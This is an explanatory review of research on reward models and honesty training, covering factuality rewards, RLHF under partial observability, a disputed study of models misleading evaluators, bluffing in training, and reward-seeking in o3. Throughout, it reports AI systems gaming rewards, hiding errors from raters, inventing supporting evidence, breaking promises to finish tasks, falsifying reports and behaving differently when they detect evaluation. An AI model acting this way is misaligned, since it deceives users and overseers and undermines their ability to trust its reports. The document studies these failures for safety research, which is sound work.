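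The audit can flag a correct key when all the strong models share a mistake, because their answers then produce the same pattern as a wrong key. Land and Bikel found six such flags among 165 expert-written science questions whose keys they trusted. A benchmark's owners can use the method to choose which questions to check, but someone still has to look up the answers.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models with better benchmark scores produce better results. When 113 reward models each picked one of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding, those with higher factuality scores tended to pick better answers. The link was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Reward models with overall scores from about 50 to 69 produced about equally good policies, as long as they came from the same family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts.

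### Training a reward model on truth

If training on preference data leads a reward model to favor the wrong answers, developers could train it on true and false statements instead. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* and found that the resulting reward models tended to have a left-leaning political bias.

They used four datasets. TruthfulQA has questions that tend to elicit misconceptions, FEVER has claims based on Wikipedia, SciQ has science questions, and the fourth is a set of 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods they generated with GPT-4 and Gemini. On each dataset, they trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models with public training data, to score the true item above the false one. They repeated the training on five splits of the data.

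They then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements that GPT-3.5 had written to be similar in style and length. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in eleven of the twelve combinations of three model sizes and four datasets. The gap was usually wider for larger models. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data also scored the left-leaning statements higher.

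Political content in the truth datasets does not appear to explain the lean. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for political keywords, checked the matches by hand, and found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other set. They removed it before training, and the lean still appeared.

Style might also explain why the reward models scored right-leaning statements lower. If false statements in the training data used more words like "not", and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could learn to mark down both. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that only counts short runs of words. On the generated facts, it leaned the same way as the neural models, so style may explain the lean on that dataset. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to theirs.

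The results by topic give some evidence about the cause of the political lean but don't settle it. In the public reward models, the lean was especially strong on climate change, where one side's statements may often fit the science better. In the truth-trained models, climate statements leaned no further left than the baseline topic, while statements about labour unions did. On the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher. This pattern doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that the models learned scientific facts and those facts favoured one party.

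Fulay and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest that the models may have learned during pretraining which topics are politically charged. Another possible cause is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the statements for both sides, made the left-leaning ones sound more like the plain facts in the training sets. A replication could use statements written by people who hold each view and have readers from both sides rate how factual each one sounds.

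The study shows that a reward model trained on checkable facts also ranks statements that nobody labelled, in ways its developers didn't choose. If they used the model to train a chatbot, those rankings would become part of the reward. The study doesn't show that these reward models scored false statements above true ones, because most of the political statements express values and can't be checked against facts.

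### Rewards that count supported claims

Another approach breaks an answer into separate claims, checks each against evidence, and rewards the answer for the claims that are supported. The reward then depends on something close to whether the answer is true. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (October 2026) rebuilt five methods for training models to be more factual, some of which work this way, and found that the details of the reward caused much of the trouble with these methods.

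One method, FactGRPO, counts the claims in an answer (T) and how many of them evidence supports (S). The main term of its reward is S/(1 + T). The extra 1 prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also rewards length, because if two answers have the same nonzero share of supported claims, the one with more claims scores higher.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Share supported | Reward |
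|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Long, equally accurate | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.78 |
| Long, less accurate | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.69 |

A policy can thus earn more reward by writing ten times as much, even if a larger share of it is wrong. It can also earn reward for irrelevant claims. In 36% of its biographies, the trained model made claims that the evidence supported but that had nothing to do with the question. The full reward includes a term for relevance, which a language model judges. Amatya and colleagues left this term out of their first run, but adding it made little difference.

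Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Under these rewards alone, a model with probability p of being right expects 3p − 1 points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above two thirds. The scheme is sensible and resembles the quizzes that make up a proper scoring rule. But training collapsed into constant refusals when Amatya and colleagues used the published code's learning rate or skipped a preparatory stage.

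The released KnowRL model declined most questions in SimpleQA, a hard set of short factual questions. That might be honest, since the untrained model got only 2% of them right. But the released model was right on only about 6% of the questions it did answer, so it had learned to refuse more often but not which questions to refuse. A model that followed the two-thirds rule would be right on at least two thirds of the questions it answered.

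FAITH, a third method, has the opposite problem to FactGRPO. Its reward model accepts an answer if its words appear anywhere in the reference answer, and the method's example answers are very short. The trained model gave one-word replies even when asked for a biography, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by about 25 percentage points.

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and tested the trained models on the same four sets of questions. Apart from two results on long answers, no method significantly beat the untrained model. This is limited evidence against the methods, because the researchers trained small add-on modules instead of the whole network, and their reproduction of FactGRPO in its original setting used only a tenth of the published training. Longer training might have brought larger gains or more of the same exploitation.

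The standard measures of factual accuracy can obscure these failures because they also count any claim that evidence supports, even if it is irrelevant. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered measured accuracy by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. Changing the source of evidence or the judge changed the scores more than any training method did.

### Right on average, wrong where it counts

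A reward model can be right about most facts and still reward false answers, and its average accuracy may barely show it. Suppose a reward model prefers the true answer on 90% of ordinary prompts, but on only 60% of prompts where the user is mistaken. If one prompt in ten has a mistaken user, its overall accuracy is 87%, just three points lower than on ordinary prompts. But a policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so on four in ten of the prompts with a mistaken user, agreeing with the mistake would earn a higher reward.

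The evidence for such a gap is good, since Shapira and colleagues and Fein and colleagues found it using different questions and methods. The evidence for a penalty on hedging is at least as good, though only for short answers to exam-style questions. Both findings rest largely on public reward models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the hedges all followed a single template. A lab's private reward model might do better in either respect.

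None of these studies establishes where the errors come from. A reward model may score an answer that agrees with the user too highly because the raters preferred such answers. In that case the model is predicting their preferences accurately, and more data from the same raters won't help. Or it may have learned a shortcut the raters would reject, which better data or an internal fix could remove. The success of the hedging fix doesn't settle this, because such a fix can remove a preference whether or not the model learned it accurately from the raters.

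Researchers could test this using questions with verified answers, independently varying whether the user states a correct view, a wrong view or none, and whether the answer is plain or hedged. The answers should be ones the policy produces on its own, including its natural mistakes. The raters whose choices trained the reward model would then judge the same pairs of answers that the reward model scores. If the raters preferred answers that corrected the user and the reward model didn't, the reward model would be at fault. If both preferred answers that agreed with a mistaken user, the fault would be in the raters' preferences. Researchers could then train a policy against that reward model and check its answers to new questions from mistaken users to see how much of the bias reaches users.

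## What happens when the grader knows less than the model?

Even careful graders who aren't swayed by flattery can reward the wrong behaviour if they don't see everything that happened. A software agent may run dozens of commands but leave only a short log, or a model may have read a long document that the grader only skimmed. This condition is called partial observability. The grader sees only part of the situation, while the model sees more or all of it.

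### When hiding an error pays

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what preference training rewards when a rater sees only part of what the model did. They assume that the rater considers what might have produced the visible part and values it at the average worth of those possibilities. A reward model that fits this rater's choices perfectly will score each result by how good it looks to the rater, so the best policy for that reward makes results look as good as possible.

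In their example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now stop or try to install a second program. If it tries, it can also add a command that discards any error message. Stopping is worth 1 to the user, a successful installation 11, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −5.

Successes always appear in the log, so a log that mentions only the driver means that the agent either stopped or failed and hid the error. A rater who finds these equally likely values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A failure shown in the log is rated −4, so the agent gets a higher rating by hiding its errors.

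The table compares the agent's three options in two cases. In the first, the installation works half the time and the rater thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. In the second, the installation works 10% of the time and the rater thinks that chance is 90%.

| Policy | First case: real worth | First case: apparent worth | Second case: real worth | Second case: apparent worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
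| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try, and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, an agent that shows its errors would serve the user best, but training favours one that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy meets their definition if, compared with the truly best policy, it looks better to raters and they overestimate it by more on average. Here the overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, since an agent could learn this behaviour by trial and error.

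In the second case, the agent should stop, but a suspicious rater would assume its silence hid a failure. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the visible error proves that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification. The agent performs worse than it would under the best policy, but raters underestimate its performance by less.

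In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who worked on the paper, illustrates both behaviors with a child who would rather play than clean the house. The child can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation, or keep carrying the broom past parents who are trying to watch television, which is overjustification.

Lang and colleagues prove that when preference training misses the best policy because of what raters can't see, at least one of these two failures must occur. The proof assumes that the events fully determine what the rater sees. It rests on an identity:

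apparent worth − real worth = average overestimate − average underestimate

If the trained policy looks better than the best policy but is really worse, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger than the same gap for the best policy. The grader must therefore overestimate the trained policy more or underestimate it less.

Mild suspicion doesn't protect the rater. In the first case, the agent gains by hiding errors until the rater thinks there is at least a five-in-six chance that a silent log conceals a failure. In simulated training, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. More suspicion would stop the hiding, but it would also make honest silence look worse, which leads to overjustification.

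Developers could try to correct for what raters infer from each log. Lang and colleagues did this in four simulated cases and recovered the best policy in three, though they attributed one success to luck. The correction failed in the first case above because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was ready to discard errors. Developers therefore can't learn how much the rater values each version, however many ratings they collect. Emmons suggests giving raters better tools for checking what an agent did, which would cost money and take up rating time.

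### More convincing, but no more correct

The theory shows what training rewards, but not how far real training moves a model toward it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long story, with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and had to choose an answer and argue for it. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the response and had access to the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, which averaged 34 per problem.

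Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the reading task with two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts on this kind of argument, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B with a reward of 1 for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among evaluators.

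Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The next table shows the results for the evaluators, who judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which model wrote them. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
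| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than right. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the run, made more errors than before the training. They tried at least as hard as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

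The evaluators' explanations suggest how the trained models fooled them. On the reading task, the original model often invented irrelevant evidence or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model invented evidence that fitted its answer and argued consistently. On the programming task, the trained model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the evaluator could easily find its mistake.

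The evaluators' stated confidence is less useful, because the payment for judging programs encouraged them to exaggerate it. A verdict given with certainty earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict at 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator who was evenly torn would average $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75%, and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a proper scoring rule and warn against reading the confidences as probabilities. Evaluators still earned the most on average by picking the verdict they thought likelier, so the scheme doesn't undermine the approval figures.

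### Rewarding correctness instead

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for choosing the right answer or passing all the tests, and correctness improved. Evaluators' approval rose slightly or fell, and their approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. On the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing because the reward didn't encourage good ones, and many evaluators chose "unsure".

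For programming, this comparison comes close to directly testing the effect of what the grader sees, because one grader checked two tests and the other checked all of them. Programs improved when the grader checked every test, but only looked better when it checked two. The graders differ in more ways on the reading task, because the original reward models judged a written argument that did not affect the correctness reward.

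### A grader that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) planned to build on the reading experiment but found a problem when they re-ran its code. The trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, and even the published starting model chose B for 88.5% of questions. They posted their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in December 2025, and it later appeared at ICLR 2026.

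They traced this to the text that the model and its grader received. The code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it rated about 86–88% of the cut stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument.

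A reward model without the full story can't check an argument against it. It can still reward answers that sound right, and a model that has read only the opening can learn to produce them. Chandna and colleagues argue that this set-up was faulty and was not the "standard RLHF pipeline" that the paper describes.

They also object that the paper never mentions these limits, which is nearly right. Its appendix lists the training inputs and omits the story from the reward model's input. But it also omits the story from the policy's input, although the policy did receive the opening, so a reader could hardly have worked out from the list what each model received.

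Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, making three changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and rewrote the prompts to have the policy reason before answering and to instruct the reward model to check the evidence. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

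To see how much the stories mattered, they ran an ablation, a version that undoes one change and keeps the others.

| Run | Model and prompts | Story access | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original | Old | Opening for the policy, nothing for the grader | Fell slightly |
| Ablation | New | Opening for the policy, nothing for the grader | Stayed near chance |
| All changes | New | Full story for both | Rose to 72% |

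The last two rows are the strongest comparison because they differ only in access to the story. Training made the model much more accurate with the story, but the model learned little without it.

The first two rows are harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in reward while accuracy falls, and by that definition it had already disappeared in the ablation, before they restored the stories. This contradicts their claim in the summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The new model or the new prompts must have mattered too, but they didn't test those separately. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, which was a strain on an academic budget.

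Their definition is also narrower than the original claim, which was that answers became more convincing without becoming more correct. A model whose accuracy stays near chance can still become more persuasive. Only human evaluators could show whether this model did, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They also didn't re-run the task-specific reward model or the programming task.

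### How much of the result survives?

The original team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They noted that common training software also cuts off long inputs, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. They said they had never prompted or rewarded the model to deceive anyone, so its deception of human evaluators was still unintended.

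The reply is more convincing about the grader than about the model. Real raters skim, so a reward model that can't check sources is a fair, if extreme, stand-in for them. But it makes little sense to ask a model about a story it hasn't read and then study how it justifies its guesses. The human evaluators at least had the story in front of them. In the earlier debate research the team cites as a precedent, judges without the full text had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

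Because the stories were cut, the model didn't know the answer to most of the reading questions, so on those it was bluffing rather than concealing something it knew. Lang and colleagues' theory, by contrast, concerns a model that knows more than its grader. Choosing the wrong answer wasn't dishonest in Friedl and colleagues' sense, but it is hard to call the model honest when it invented quotations to support that answer.

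The programming result is stronger. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The comparison run, which rewarded true correctness, probably used the same limits. If so, the limits alone can't explain why that run produced better programs while the other reward produced misleading ones.

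In that comparison run, training on true correctness improved accuracy on the reading task. The stories were presumably cut in the same way, so the model must have been able to learn something from the questions and openings alone. The critics' claim that it couldn't learn to be right is therefore a little too strong, and what the reward model couldn't see probably did more of the harm.

Both sides agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about whether this experiment shows it happening under normal conditions. Their results are compatible. Broadly the same training method produced persuasion when the grader and the model could see little of the story, and accuracy when they could see all of it. A developer who wants truthful answers should therefore worry about what the grader can check at least as much as about the training algorithm. In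 OpenAI's confession experiment, a judge that couldn't count words still rewarded honest admissions, which suggests that a grader doesn't always need to find the fault without help.

### Separating bluffing from deception

The critics' ablation simultaneously changed what the grader could see and what the model could see. A better experiment would vary the two separately. The most informative run would show the model the whole story and the grader none of it, because only then would the model have more information than its grader, as the theory assumes.

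Suppose a polished argument raises approval from 50% to 70%, whichever answer it defends. If the grader can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the model gains 20 points from polish and nothing from accuracy. If a grader who can read the story approves right answers 30 points more often than wrong ones, accuracy raises approval more than polish does, but polish still raises it. So even if accuracy rose, the 28% of answers that Chandna and colleagues' best model got wrong may also have become more convincing.

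Researchers could give the grader no story, a short extract, the full story, or only a tool that verifies quotations, and repeat each version several times with the same model and prompts. Human evaluators would then judge answers from before and after training, with the full story and a fixed time limit. The main measure would be how often they approved wrong answers. If this rate rose after training only when the grader lacked the story, the cause would be the grader's ignorance. If it rose just as much when the grader had the full story, the cause would more likely be a preference for persuasive writing. If it rose only when the model's own copy of the story was cut, the original result would reflect the model bluffing about text it had not seen.

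A version of this experiment with programming tasks would be cheaper, because researchers can change how many tests the grader runs. Wen and colleagues have already tried running two tests and running all of them. Trying five, ten or twenty, without the limits on length, would show how many tests a grader must run before writing a correct program becomes the easiest way to earn the reward.

Researchers should also record which questions the model could answer before training, when it had the full story and nobody was grading its argument, so that they can distinguish deception from ignorance. If training made it argue for the wrong answer to those questions, but it still gave the right one when asked without a grader, it would be concealing something it knew.

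## Does training reach honesty, and does it depend on beliefs about the grader?

A grader that runs more tests can give honest work a higher reward than bluffing, but a model may still learn to bluff. Scoring-rule theorems describe a reporter who already maximises a known reward. Training has to produce that behaviour in small steps, and it can end with a model that behaves differently. Similarly, five scoring rules, all proper, produced forecasters of very different quality. The model also never sees the reward rule, so its honesty may depend on what it guesses the rule to be.

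### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

Suppose a model has to judge whether a program has a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and running the program shows whether it does. If it answers "correct", no set of tests can rule out a bug. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a reward of b for every "correct" verdict and r for a "buggy" verdict if the program does fail on the given input. A model that answers "correct" about a buggy program therefore always receives b.

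If the model's failing inputs pass the check with probability p, an honest attempt gets an average reward of pr and a bluff gets b. The honest attempt therefore has the higher average reward when pr is greater than b.

If p = 0.75, b = 0.5 and r = 0.6, an attempt earns 0.45 on average and pr/b is 0.9. Training uses GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with its group's average. In a group of eight answers to the same buggy program, with four bluffs and four attempts, the average reward is 0.475. Bluffs score 0.025 above that and attempts, on average, 0.025 below, so training makes bluffs more common. If r is 0.8 instead, an attempt earns 0.60 on average, pr/b is 1.2, and training makes attempts more common.

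In the first case, training gets stuck on bluffing, even though a model that was both honest and skilled would earn the highest reward. A model that always found a valid failing input would earn 0.6, more than any bluffer. But at its current skill the model earns more by bluffing, and each update makes it practise finding such inputs less.

### Where honesty collapsed

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold on three kinds of task. In the logic task, the model reads facts and rules about 20 statements and decides whether a goal follows from them. The model earns b for answering "it follows", which corresponds to "correct", even without a valid proof. It earns r for answering "it doesn't follow" if it also lists every statement that does follow and a checker accepts the list. The second task is the one about buggy programs.

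The third task uses grade-school math problems, and the model gets the guaranteed reward for saying "I don't know". Collapse in this task means the model claims ignorance instead of answering.

They counted a run as surviving if the model gave the honest verdict at least 60% of the time at the end, and as collapsed if it did so at most 20% of the time. The table shows the nearest ratios on either side of the change between survival and collapse, with p measured before the main training. "Sharpened" models had extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, which raised p.

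| Task and model | Starting p | pr/b where every run collapsed | pr/b where every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two-step, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three-step, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
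| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. That is a good result for a rule with no fitted constants, but most entries are based on one or two runs and the ranges for code are wide.

The mathematics result shows how far training can fall short of the best policy. At a ratio of 0.78, a wrong answer loses about 9 points and a right one earns 1, so a model that maximised this reward would answer whenever it was at least 90% sure. A model that gets 70% of grade-school problems right could presumably be that sure of many of them, yet after training it answered at most 3% of them. The same kind of failure may explain the collapse into constant refusals that Amatya and colleagues saw with KnowRL.

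### Why a real check can rescue honesty

Bottman and Oblomkov built a lottery to test whether the check itself mattered or only the average reward. The lottery gave a reward of r for an honest verdict with probability equal to the starting model's p, regardless of the quality of the supporting evidence. At the start of training, the lottery and the real checker gave the same reward on average.

On two-step logic problems at a ratio of 0.95, honesty in all four runs under the checker first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs collapsed. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at making them, and p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86. At that ratio, honest attempts earn more reward than bluffs once p passes 0.81. The lottery rewarded valid and invalid attempts alike, so it gave the model no incentive to raise p.

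Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. As long as bluffs earn more reward, they displace attempts, and the model has fewer chances to improve. If attempts become too rare, most groups of answers contain only bluffs, all with the same reward, and training has nothing to reinforce. Two runs with the same settings can therefore end differently. At 0.93, one of two runs under the checker recovered, although both had looked alike for the first 30 steps.

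Before running three-step logic problems at 0.92, they also predicted that each run under the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and that each lottery run had no chance. No run recovered. The checker runs ended at 20% to 47% honest and were still climbing slowly, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less.

### Why honesty dips first

Runs slightly above the threshold usually get worse before they improve, although they should improve from the start. This happens because the training data includes correct programs, and each update that teaches the model to call those programs "correct" also makes it more likely to call buggy programs "correct".

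Bottman and Oblomkov work out when honesty rises at a given step:

pr/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_correct × c) / (W_buggy × b)

The weighting in p favors buggy programs on which the model is undecided. If h is the chance that the model calls a program buggy, each W is the sum of h(1 − h) over the programs of that kind. This product is large when the model is undecided and zero when it always gives the same verdict. The gap c is how much more reward the right verdict gets than the wrong one on correct programs, and s measures how strongly an update on one kind of program changes verdicts on the other.

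κ is 1 when the model is equally undecided about both kinds of program, s is 1, and c equals b. Honesty then rises from the start only if the ratio is above 2. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, W_correct shrinks, κ falls towards zero, and the simple threshold applies again.

On two-step logic problems at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to at least 94%. On code at a ratio of 1.25, honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended, which is why the ranges for code are so wide.

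A run that trained the coder only on buggy programs supports the explanation. After ten steps, the model identified 92% of buggy programs, compared with 26% when the data also contained correct ones. But by step 30 it called every correct program buggy, because the training data included no correct programs.

### Paying too much for honesty

The same spillover can also happen in the opposite direction. If r is very high, updates on buggy programs push the model so strongly towards "buggy" that it begins to call correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from their measurements of the starting models that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2.

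After 100 steps at a ratio of 2, the two code models accepted 79% and 78% of correct programs, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, they accepted only 45% and 52%, although they identified 93% and 87% of buggy programs. Each result comes from a single training run.

A reporter who maximised the reward would never raise these false alarms. A correct program has no failing input, so calling it buggy always gets a reward of zero, while calling it correct gets a reward of b. The false alarms happen because an update on one question changes answers to another, an effect that scoring-rule theorems leave out.

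### Training generously, then cutting the pay

Since a more skilled model can stay honest with a smaller reward, Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high r and lowering it once the model succeeds often enough for the lower ratio to be safe.

One model trained on two-step logic problems for 100 steps at a ratio r of 3, which raised p from 0.77 to 0.87. The ratio was then cut to 1.06, though the same cut would have brought it to 0.95 for the original model. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps. When the first 100 steps used the lottery instead, p didn't rise, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%.

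The three-step problems gave stronger evidence. After sharpening, three runs at the lower reward never fell below 67% honest, while three runs that had the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. But all three sharpened runs started from the same model, so they don't show how reliably sharpening works.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by giving no reward for unsupported verdicts. In the logic task, the model can support either verdict, and rewarding only valid support kept it at least 90% honest throughout. The schedule is more useful for questions like whether a program is correct, where one of the answers has no checkable proof even when it is true.

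### Does a bluffing model still know the answer?

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the internal activity of the two-step logic model before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed. Given one problem where the goal followed and one where it didn't, the probe scored the first higher between 92% and 99% of the time. The collapsed models' internal activity therefore still distinguished the two kinds of problem, even though their reports no longer did.

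The probe would still have misled a developer who kept its original cutoff. Training had raised the scores of false goals, so at that cutoff the probe classed 55% to 98% of them as following from the facts, in agreement with the bluff. To correct the cutoff, the developer would need some problems with known answers.

The models in these experiments had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and programs or answer keys set the rewards. With preference data, b would be the reward for a confident claim that the rater can't check, and p would be the chance that the rater accepts the evidence for an honest answer. The same comparison might then apply, but p could rise without more attempts being valid. Unlike a program or answer key, a rater may accept more attempts because they have become more persuasive, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

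### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model may be honest after training because it has a habit of telling the truth, or because it has learned that the grader rewards honesty.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research tried to separate these two explanations by changing what a model believed. They used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

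They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how an AI behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

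Setting the grader's preferences against another party's matters because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early tests. They also avoided stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, because capable models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test and do what they think the real evaluator wants.

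In the main honesty test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task. A supervisor grants access only if the model promises never to use the tool. The model can keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break the promise and finish.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
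|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about what the grader wanted changed the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late version. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made the model mostly honest.

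A second test made the model choose between falsifying regulatory reports and facing bad consequences for reporting accurately. As before, the two beliefs led to similar rates of falsification in the early version and very different rates in the late one.

### Honesty that depends on a guess

In one respect, the late version is closer than the early one to the reporter in a scoring-rule theorem, because it does what it believes will be rewarded. But a model that has to infer the reward rule will be honest only where it infers that honesty is rewarded.

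Suppose a model assigns probability q to the grader checking for broken promises. Breaking the promise earns 1 point if the grader doesn't check and loses 4 points if it does. Keeping the promise earns 0 points either way. A model that maximises expected reward keeps its promise when 4q is greater than 1 − q, or when q is above 0.2.

Honesty learned this way can fail even when the grader is careful. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, warns that it could fail if oversight changes or if the model realises that nobody is monitoring it. A model could get full marks in every honesty evaluation because it recognises when it is being evaluated.

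### How strong is the evidence?

Much of the support comes from tests of coding style choices in which neither option is better. For example, the researchers taught the models that the grader preferred single quotation marks and that users preferred double ones. They tested three such style choices with every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. To do this, they trained 36 separate copies of each version of o3.

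On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader's style grew during training. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the models hadn't simply become more likely to follow whatever the documents described. The growth was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on longer exercises that required the model to use tools.

The late version might also have recalled the documents more often, since it mentioned them more in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The preference for the grader still grew, but on ten of the task sets this filter left at most 1.1% of the early version's answers. The check covered only coding style, so better recall could still explain part of the difference in promise-breaking.

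As another check, the researchers trained three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests also followed the grader more than the models they were trained from. For the one based on GPT-OSS-120B, the average effect on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

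The study covers one training run of one model family, and developers would normally add safety training before release, so the results don't show how often a released model would break promises. There are signs of related behaviour in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 had internal signs of being aware of a grader it never mentioned. That awareness alone doesn't mean the model acted to please the grader.

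### Advisers with a stake in the answer

The promise test gave the model a guess about its reward. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, June 2026) presents an adviser benchmark that instead states the payoff in the prompt and makes the model's interest differ from the reader's. The benchmark is based on a game that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982.

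An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a reader, who then picks a number. The reader wants to match the true number, but the adviser wants the reader to pick one slightly higher. The difference is called the bias. Economists call this setup cheap talk, because the message itself doesn't affect either one's payoff and the reader can't check it.

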